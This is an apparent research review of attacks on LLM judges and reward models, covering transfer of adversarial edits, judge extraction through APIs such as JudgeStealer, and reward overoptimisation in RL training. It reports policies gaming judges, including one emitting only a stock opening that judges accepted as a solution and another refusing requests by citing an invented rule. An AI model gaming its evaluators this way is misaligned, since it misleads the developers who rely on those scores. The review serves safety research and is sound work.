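- In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the same fixed strings got wrong solutions accepted 58.1% of the time by one judge, 27.5% by another, and at most 23% by judges from the Qwen and Gemma families.
- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) covers judges that score images. Its main attack, which the researchers optimised on small open models, raised scores from larger models and from closed commercial ones. A rival method was erratic, and in one test it lowered GPT-5's score by 2.271 points.

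### Reconciling the results

The most likely explanation is that a general strategy transfers better than an edit fitted to one answer. BITE tunes one answer to one judge, so the winning version may work only for that answer and judge, or may have scored well by chance. The preamble generator has to find instructions that work across many questions, so luck and one-off effects tend to average out. It can still learn the training judge's consistent biases, which would explain why the preambles lost a quarter to a half of their gain with other judges.

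The two studies also use different measures. Alazraki and colleagues report average changes in score, while the BITE matrix shows how often the score rises. Suppose a second judge gives an edited answer one point more in 40% of cases, the same score in 50%, and one point less in 10%. The transfer rate is only 40%, but the average gain is 0.3 points, about the same as the preambles' gain on GPT-4o mini.

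The BITE matrix has no fair baseline either. Attacks tuned against a judge have a 100% success rate on that judge, because the test included only successful attacks. If the same judge scored those answers again, some of the successes would probably disappear. Part of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore be noise in the scoring.

Even so, an attack learned from many questions does not always transfer to other judges. The null model's handwritten text worked on hundreds of unseen questions but failed on the Llama judges, probably because it exploits how a particular model processes a form. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger counterexample in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies on about 117,000 questions to score well with the small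 judges. The policies earned nearly top marks from the judges they were trained against, but whether they also scored well with gpt-oss-120b depended on how the small judge was trained.

When the small judge had learned from the large judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, the policies scored very well with both judges. One policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused requests, cited an invented rule against them, and praised its own refusal. This policy also did well with GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. When the small judge had learned only from the scores, the policies ended up scoring poorly with gpt-oss-120b.

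The small judges' agreement with the large one on ordinary answers does not explain this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without the reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with it scored 85.9, yet only the smaller one produced attacks that carried over. This is the best evidence here that models inherit weaknesses from the models they learn from. Such inheritance doesn't explain why the attacks worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges, although OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b and they may share training data. The policies based on two other models did less well on that benchmark.

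### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would give two attackers the same edits, the same judge and the same total number of queries. One attacker would tune each answer separately, as BITE does. The other would learn a single rule from many questions and then apply it to new questions without any more feedback. The researchers would have unfamiliar judges score both sets of answers, and would have the original judge score them again to remove the effect of lucky scores. For each attacker they would calculate

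share retained = average gain on new judges / average gain on the original judge when it rescores,

after adjusting for how widely each judge spreads its scores. If general habits are what carry over, the attacker with the single rule should retain a clearly larger share. If the shares are about equal, the published difference probably comes from the choice of judges, the kinds of edit or the way the studies counted success.

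A third attacker, who learns from several judges at once, would show whether variety in judges matters more than variety in questions. The judges should include some that are known to be related, such as a model and another trained on its reasoning. Otherwise, a preference shared only by related judges could be mistaken for one that all judges share. Human raters would also need to compare the answers to distinguish gaming from better writing. Yang and colleagues could do part of this with little extra work by having each judge rescore the answers tuned on it and publishing the average changes in score beside the success rates.

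## Experiments in copying an evaluator through its API

Attacks carry over best when the surrogate resembles the target. Model extraction can produce such a surrogate by recovering the target's weights or, more often, by training a smaller model to imitate its behaviour. Researchers have recovered a single layer of weights from large commercial language models. Training a model to roughly imitate another model's judgements takes a few hundred queries and about an hour.

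### Recovering the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easily an attacker can recover a simple model. A logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability p. The attacker can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β,

where x is the input, w the list of weights and β the constant. Each query gives one equation, so a model with 100 features takes 101 queries to solve.

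Tramèr and colleagues trained four models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then copied them. The two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries. The two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013, and the researchers used confidence scores to tell the branches apart. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested, and the slowest attack took 35 minutes. Without confidence scores, attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

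Nobody can recover a neural network's exact weights from its outputs, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, in a common type of network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. At best, an attacker can make a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, made such copies of networks with one hidden layer, using outputs with 64-bit precision.

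In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer multiplies the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they depend on only h numbers, so after slightly more than h queries, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals h (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage). The same lists reveal the matrix, apart from a linear transformation that the outputs cannot determine. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

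Recovering a judge's last layer is of little use for gaming it, because most of the assessment of an answer happens in earlier layers. Older methods for recovering those layers do not scale to language models, partly because they rely on very small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

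### Accuracy and fidelity

Most extraction attacks imitate the target's behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish how often a copy gives the right answer (accuracy) from how often it gives the target's answer (fidelity). If a spam filter misclassifies 5% of messages, a copy that classifies every message correctly has 100% accuracy but only 95% fidelity. That copy would suit a rival company, but it wouldn't help a spammer find the original's mistakes.

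An attacker can make an accurate copy of a model with very few queries. In one experiment, the attacker had the target's training pictures but not the labels, and asked the target to label only 250 of them. The copy read house numbers with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the target.

Fidelity is much harder to achieve on unusual inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained several copies of a clothing-picture classifier on the same set of answers, changing only the random choices in training. The copies agreed with each other on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of random noise. When two copies disagree, at least one must differ from the target, so the average copy differed from the target on at least 16% of the altered pictures and at least 3% of the ordinary ones.

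Some weaknesses provably take too many queries to find in practice. A network with only 12 hidden units can behave normally on all but one of 4.3 billion possible inputs (if each input value has 256 levels), and in the worst case an attacker needs billions of queries to find the exception. Such networks are artificial, but they show why a copy can pass every ordinary test and still lack a flaw in the original.

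### How JudgeStealer works

Language models are also cheap to imitate for particular jobs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes spending under $300 to copy commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes imitating the safety filtering of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for under $85 in API fees per attack, and reports a rule-matching rate above 0.92.

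Sun and colleagues designed JudgeStealer specifically to copy LLM judges and reward models. The attacker starts with a large pool of questions, each with three answers from different chatbots, and has to decide which ones to send to the judge. The first 80 questions are random. After that, the attacker repeatedly draws 100 candidates and picks the 20 with the highest total on three measures:

- how different the question and its answers are from those already sent;
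- how unsure the copy is about the scores;
- how easily the copy changes its verdict when the attacker pads the answers or swaps their order.

The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. With these settings, a budget of 600 queries covers 200 questions, 120 of them chosen by the attacker.

The attacker then derives comparisons and rankings from the scores. If the three answers got 8, 6 and 5, the first beats the other two and the second beats the third, which gives the full ranking. Three queries therefore yield seven training examples: three scores, three comparisons and a ranking. Some of the derived labels are wrong because judges' scores do not always match their direct comparisons.

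The copy is a small language model. Its training penalizes scores close to the judge's less than distant ones. If the judge gave a 7, the copy initially learns to put about 94% of the probability on 7, 2% each on 6 and 8, and a little on scores further away. It trains first on scores, then on comparisons, then on rankings, and finally on all three together. Without the last step, the copy loses some of its ability to score, and its exact agreement with GPT-5.4 falls from 38% to 27%. The whole process took 66 minutes with a budget of 600 queries.

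### How closely the copies matched

The table shows how often a copy with 1.7 billion parameters gave the same result as the judge on questions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Comparisons allow ties, and a ranking counts as the same only if all three places match. The first figure in each cell is for a simple baseline that sends the judge random examples of all three tasks and trains on the replies. The second is for JudgeStealer.

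| Judge | Exact score | Comparison | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25% / 38% | 56% / 77% | 63% / 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% / 38% | 79% / 76% | 50% / 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34% / 39% | 83% / 84% | 59% / 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35% / 50% | 83% / 85% | 58% / 62% |

The copies are much better at predicting which answer a judge will prefer than what score it will give. The copy of GPT-5.4 missed the score by 1.8 points on average. (The paper's abstract reports 73.3% accuracy for single scores, counting any score within one point as correct.) A copy with 32 billion parameters did better, matching GPT-5.4 on 50% of scores, 90% of comparisons and 78% of rankings.

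Sun and colleagues also copied UniRRM, a dedicated reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The 1.7-billion-parameter copy's scores differed from UniRRM's by 0.64 points on average. It agreed with UniRRM on 84% of comparisons and picked the same best answer 80% of the time. The simple baseline's figures were 1.06 points, 77% and 74%. UniRRM's weights are public, so a real attacker could download it instead, but the test still gives some indication of how well the method might work on a private reward model.

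The researchers wrote the judging prompts themselves, so they knew the marking scheme each LLM judge used. Operators often keep their judging prompts private. JudgeStealer might still work against a hidden prompt because it trains on the judge's scores, but this experiment did not test that.

### How much is easy to copy

For three of the four judges in the table, the simple baseline came within three points of JudgeStealer on comparisons, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was ahead. It matched only 56% of GPT-5.4's comparisons, possibly because it spread its queries over three tasks. When Sun and colleagues spent all 600 queries on random comparisons, the copy matched 83% of GPT-5.4's comparisons on Alpaca, better than JudgeStealer's 77%. On questions from a second dataset, GPT4All, JudgeStealer did better, with 78% to the baseline's 75%.

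Choosing the questions carefully made little difference. When the researchers kept the rest of JudgeStealer but picked questions at random, agreement with GPT-5.4 fell by about one point on exact scores, one to four points on comparisons and less than one point on rankings.

Training the copy on written explanations as well helped much more with comparisons than with exact scores. JudgeStealer's agreement on comparisons rose from 77% to 88%, and the baseline's rose from 56% to 85%. JudgeStealer's agreement on exact scores hardly changed. GPT-5.4 explained only its scores, and a smaller model wrote the reasoning for the comparisons and rankings.

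Some of the agreement may not come from copying, since any two competent judges will usually prefer a correct answer to a nonsensical one. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the small models agreed with each judge before training, so it is unclear how many of a particular judge's preferences the copies learned and how many they already shared.

### What agreement means for gaming

Agreement on ordinary answers is a poor measure of how useful a copy is to an attacker. A copy that always scores one point higher than the judge never matches its score, but an attacker can still use it to find the best edit. Another copy might match the judge on nearly every ordinary answer but fail to reproduce the judge's bias toward padded answers.

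An attacker needs the copy to predict how an edit will change the judge's score. For each edit, let g be the true change and e the copy's error, so that the copy predicts g + e. The attacker chooses the edit with the largest prediction. If g and e are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the average share of the predicted gain that turns out to be real is

σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_e²),

where σ_g and σ_e are the standard deviations of g and e. If the copy's errors are typically as large as the true changes, half of the predicted gain is real. If they are twice as large, a fifth is.

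Even a poor copy can help, because an attacker can easily test many edits on it. Suppose the copy's errors in predicting score changes have the same standard deviation, σ_g, as the true changes. The edit that the copy scores highest out of 1,000 would then raise the judge's score by about 2.3σ_g on average, while the best of 25 edits tested directly on a judge with no random variation would raise it by about 2.0σ_g.

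This calculation is probably too favorable to the attacker, because it assumes that the copy's errors stay about the same size however hard the attacker searches. A long search is likely to find strange answers that only the copy scores highly. The test answers in the JudgeStealer experiments were normal chatbot replies, whereas exploits can look nothing like them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, reports that judges often accept responses containing no solution.

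JudgeStealer gives its copy no direct evidence of how the judge responds to padding, which is what an attacker would most like to know. It searches for questions on which padding affects the copy's judgments, but then sends the judge only the unpadded answers.

### Whether attacks on a copy work on the original

Sun and colleagues did not build exploits on their copies or test any on the original judges. Earlier researchers had done this with other kinds of model. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*), Papernot and colleagues were the first to steal a model and use the copy to craft inputs that fooled the original. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar result for BERT, an early language model whose copy had weaknesses like those of the original. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) applies an extracted reward to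 commercial chatbots, but not to an evaluator.

Many papers cite later attacks as a reason to worry about extraction. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) mentioned evading spam filters, and Yao and colleagues make a similar argument about guardrails. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) says that attackers can use a stolen model to create adversarial inputs, citing 2017 work by Papernot and colleagues. None of this work shows that an exploit developed on a stolen copy of an LLM judge works against the original.

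The closest evidence on whether exploits transfer from a copied evaluator to the original is Liu and colleagues' experiment with small judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained to score well with a small judge also scored well with gpt-oss-120b only if the small judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, not just its scores. JudgeStealer's main results come from copies trained only on scores, which suggests that exploits developed against those copies might not work on the original. However, Liu and colleagues studied training methods, not theft through an API.

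### Problems with how researchers evaluate theft

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that few stated a threat model, and some of those that did ran experiments that did not match it. Nearly all the papers used at least one of three standard datasets of small images, so their results may not hold for harder tasks.

The papers also used different measures of success, and no measure appeared in all of them. Some reported accuracy, some fidelity and some transferability, which is the share of attacks built on the copy that also fool the target. In twelve papers that reported transferability, the maximum change allowed to the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, where 1 is the full range of a pixel. Larger changes make it easier to fool any classifier, so high transferability may be weak evidence that the copy is good. The review left out papers that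 measured only transferability, so it understates how much researchers have studied these attacks.

Query budgets were often unrealistic. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and attacks that started without real pictures usually needed millions. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed models in which most allowed no outside queries, and others allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000. By these standards, the JudgeStealer study has a clear threat model and a realistic budget, but it does not measure transferability, which matters most for gaming.

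The value of copying also depends on how many answers the attacker wants to improve. JudgeStealer used 600 queries on GPT-5.4, enough for 24 direct attacks with BITE at 25 queries each. An attacker with one essay would do better to query the judge directly. A copy makes more sense for an attacker with hundreds of answers, who could use it to shortlist edits and then check the best ones with a few queries to the real judge.

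## How training on reward scores acts as an attack

A policy in training produces hundreds of thousands of answers, and the developer scores every one, so the policy can improve them without a copy of the evaluator.

### What the training update needs

For a given prompt, let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives answer a, and r(a) the reward model's score for that answer. Training tries to raise the average reward,

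J = Σ π(a) · r(a),

where the sum covers every possible answer. The policy's weights affect how often each answer comes up but not what it would score, so r(a) counts as a constant when we differentiate with respect to the weights:

∇J = Σ r(a) · ∇π(a).

There are far too many possible answers to add up. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) · ∇ log π(a), so

∇J = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π(a),

which is an average over the answers that the policy itself writes. The developer can estimate an average from a sample. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the estimate is

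∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ (r(aᵢ) − b) · ∇ log π(aᵢ),

where b is a baseline such as the policy's usual score. Subtracting it reduces noise and leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The last formula uses only the reward model's score for each answer and takes gradients only through the policy. The policy is therefore a black-box attacker in form, and the formula closely resembles the one that Ilyas and colleagues used against image classifiers, with sampled answers in place of noise patterns.

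Suppose a policy can give only two answers, an honest one and an exploit that scores one point more, and a single weight controls the odds between them. If the policy gives the exploit with probability p, the average update to that weight is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so training reinforces a rare exploit slowly at first and much faster once it is common.

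Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version for a simplified policy with a single prompt. An answer's influence on the update is its probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Reward errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives therefore have little effect. But the probability below which their theorem guarantees this shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it offers little assurance about long runs.

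### A policy compared with an API customer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes enough detail to count the rewards in a large training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step (16 for each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million scored answers. Simple rules produced these rewards, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers used preference-trained reward models only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. If the batch size stayed the same, those models produced at most about 205,000 scores.

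A smaller academic run used rewards on the same order of magnitude. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 307,200 rewards.

| Who receives the scores | Number |
|---|---|
| BITE, improving one answer | 25 |
| JudgeStealer, copying a judge | 600 in the main example |
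| Random search for the null model's text (AlpacaEval) | At least 3,840 |
| DeepSeek-R1, preference rewards | At most about 205,000 |
| Policy in Wang and colleagues' runs | 307,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rule-based rewards | About 5.3 million |
| Accounts that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude | Over 16 million exchanges |

The last row shows that outsiders can match a training run's budget if they use enough accounts.

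R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, so it made only about 26 attempts at each, almost exactly as many as BITE makes at one answer. BITE starts over with the next answer, while training stores successful tactics in the policy's weights, where they affect its response to every later prompt. In this respect, the policy is closer to the preamble generator, whose instructions worked on questions and judges it had not encountered before.

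A policy's queries to the reward model are answers sampled from its current output distribution. The policy has no intent, at least at the start, so it does not choose queries to learn about the reward model, whereas an API customer can submit something bizarre to see what happens.

The developer has advantages that an API provider lacks. Every query passes through the developer's own computers, the developer knows that they all come from one source, and it can pause to inspect the answers or return to an earlier version of the policy. But the developer can't do the equivalent of banning an account, because a policy that receives no rewards learns nothing. It has to let the search continue and judge when it has stopped being useful.

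### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. A model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the model's usual answers. KL divergence measures the difference.

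To calculate it, replace each answer by its rank u, a number from 0 (the worst answer the model could give) to 1 (the best). Ordinary answers have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected answers:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n. With n = 16, the natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.84 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

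Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, selecting the better one cannot produce a divergence above log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so unlikely that the n samples rarely include duplicates, as with long free-form text.

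Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, since doubling n adds at most about 0.7 nats of drift. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further because each small update starts from where the last one ended. Some of Wang and colleagues' policies drifted 64 nats, which would take best-of-n at least 10²⁸ samples.

### Where the quality peaks

Researchers studying overoptimisation need a proxy reward to optimise and a gold reward that better measures the quality the proxy stands for. Human ratings would be the natural gold reward, but they are expensive to collect in bulk. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded both rewards.

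One of their best-of-n examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, for which the proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The "gold" reward was also a model that made mistakes, and the experiment does not capture errors that the gold model would share with its proxies.

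Averaged over many prompts, the results followed simple curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward was

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how much each unit of distance helps at first, and b describes how quickly that benefit turns into harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted new results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to zero distance, because its slope becomes infinite there.

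For best-of-n, the gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b). The table uses illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL (at most) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

With these values, 16 samples achieve 90% of the largest possible gain, and the other 132 samples up to the peak add little.

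For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain is 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79, so a small improvement in the proxy can allow much more training. In both cases, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

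Larger proxies had better curves. For reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same at every proxy size while *b* fell, which moves the peak outwards and upwards. More data also raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between the two rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

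Random error in the proxy would explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, because part of each apparent gain is luck, as it is when choosing edits with an imperfect copy of a judge. But normally distributed error would only slow the rise, not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

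They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that can. Much more capable models are now in training, so this warning matters more than it did in 2022.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

The reinforcement learning curve also fits some training methods that learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 preferred the answers these methods produced. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data do not show that the logarithm is needed.

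The fall in gold reward is less consistent. In Wang and colleagues' runs, proxy reward kept rising while gold reward levelled off. They measure the unearned share of the gain as

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward),

with both rewards in standard deviations. By the end of training it was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. In one run it was only 7% after 50 steps and 39% after 600, with gold reward peaking at step 370, so nearly everything the policy gained late in training was unearned.

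Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. Their evidence is a single run with a looser penalty, in which gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in two runs with tighter penalties. But gold reward fell by between 0 and 0.10 in the main runs, so the drop in the looser run was not unusual. Longer training might also have turned the plateau into a decline.

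When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This is why *DeepSeek-R1* limits preference rewards to 400 steps. However, a helpfulness score is not meant to measure programming skill, so part of the decline may be a trade-off between two abilities rather than gaming. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) provides a cleaner case, in which the proxy learned to predict an expert model's scores. Overoptimisation began within 200 steps. The researchers corrected the proxy by updating it with new scores, but overoptimisation recurred in every round. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written feedback resisted overoptimisation better.

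Newer work gives a clearer picture of how much data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain is proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When K is the smaller quantity, the policy could safely go further. When log M is smaller, extra distance cannot help and may do harm. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, for which log M is about 11, and ten times as many pairs would add only 2.3.

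They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains far better than M or √M did, though for the smallest proxy its fit was statistically indistinguishable from that of log M. By the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only about 40%. Wang and colleagues instead measured the unearned share in best-of-64 selection, which fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000. More data may therefore do more to make a proxy's score accurate than to raise the quality achievable with it.

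Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of saved answers, and did not train a policy. Their rule for K probably does not apply unchanged to reinforcement learning, which needs a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same gain. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the proxies were trained on at most 20,000 pairs, which gives a log M of about 10, yet gold reward did not collapse in policies whose KL divergence was several times that.

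Their proof also shows that overoptimisation is avoidable in principle, using a proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. This proxy pulls its estimates towards the average where it has little evidence, so the gain it predicts is, on average, the gain the policy gets. Ordinary reward models do not reliably make this adjustment for unfamiliar answers.

### How a KL penalty limits the search

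Developers often train on r(a) minus a penalty, β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. If training finds the best policy for this combined objective, that policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A reward model is usually most reliable on answers like those in its training data, which often come from the starting model or a similar one, so the penalty keeps the policy where the scores mean most.

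Suppose the starting model writes a certain exploit once in a billion answers. The exploit must score β · ln(10⁹), or about 20.7β, higher than the ordinary answers to become as common as all of them combined. That lead is 20.7 points when β = 1, but only about 0.1 when β = 0.005, the value in Wang and colleagues' main runs. A weak penalty therefore permits almost any exploit in the long run. A short run is protected because the policy is unlikely to produce the exploit in 300,000 samples.

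That second protection does not work against exploits that a policy can reach gradually. In one combination of policy and reward model, Wang and colleagues found that the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or pieces of words). Slightly longer answers were common from the start, and each increase made the next one easier to find.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty worked like stopping early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the penalty did not improve gold reward and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

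### Where the penalty fails

The penalty gives little protection when the reward model's error is on something the policy already does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with five possible answers that start with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Average true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates the two rarest answers, optimisation raises true reward to about 0.67 before it falls. When the proxy's largest error is on the most common answer, true reward falls from the beginning, even though the largest error is the same size in both cases. A policy that always gives the most common answer is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while one that always gives the rarest is 5.3 nats away. A limit of one nat would therefore block the shift to the rarest answer but allow the shift to the most common one.

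Small errors can also do a lot of damage when β is low. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression for the damage, which depends on the exponential of the proxy's error. If the proxy overrates an answer by half a point and β is 0.1, that answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the others as it would be under the gold reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting trade-off for a simple neural reward model. Lowering β lets the policy optimise reward more strongly but amplifies the proxy's errors, so only some values of β are safe. The safe range is narrower when an imperfect proxy is also used to weight the training examples.

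A third failure involves rare but enormous errors in the reward model. Suppose a policy gives its usual answers 99% of the time, and 1% of the time gives an answer that the starting model would produce once in a trillion. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.22 nats. If the reward model mistakenly scores the strange answer 1,000 points above normal, the average reward rises by 10, although the policy is no more useful than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough for the KL penalty to outweigh them. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty keeps increasing true usefulness. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so the result is more a warning about future sources of reward than a description of those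 models.

Finally, the effect of the penalty depends on which model the developer measures distance from. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which reset the measured distance to zero. This kind of penalty slows drift within each period but doesn't limit total drift over 10,400 steps. That is less dangerous with rule-based rewards, which are harder to game than a learned score. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable in large-scale training.

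## What policies exploit in training runs

A policy in training can exploit only the evaluator flaws that its own answers trigger. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an example from a failed training run on reasoning problems. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the policy's answers with a correct reference answer and returned yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only a stock opening, of the kind that introduces a worked solution, and the judge usually accepted it even though no reasoning or answer followed.

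The training update used only the ones and zeros, so accept-or-reject feedback was enough to find the flaw. Ordinary solutions often begin with such an opening, so the policy probably only had to stop early now and then. Suppose it solved 40% of the problems and the judge accepted a bare opening 70% of the time. The bare opening would then earn 0.7 on average and an honest attempt only 0.4, so training would reinforce early stops. If the policy solved 95% of the problems, honest attempts would earn more than bare openings. A flaw of this kind is therefore most dangerous when the problems are hard for the policy.

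### Judges that accept empty answers

The researchers then tested ten empty answers on other judges. Six were short openings in various languages, and four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The table shows how often each judge marked them correct, averaged over the ten, on five sets of questions. The last column gives the highest rate for any one empty answer on any one set.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | Natural reasoning | School arithmetic | School competition maths | Olympiad-level maths | Overall | Worst case |
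|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 77% | 83% | 88% | 89% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 62% | 88% | 79% | 54% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 20% | 22% | 18% | 4% | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 15% | 13% | 22% | 4% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1% | 3% | 5% | 26% | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 6% | under 1% | 6% | 37% |

Models built specifically to check answers had the same weakness. General-Verifier accepted only 10% of the empty answers overall, but a single opening led it to accept them on 87% of the Olympiad-level problems. A policy needs only one answer that works, so the worst case matters more to a developer than the average.

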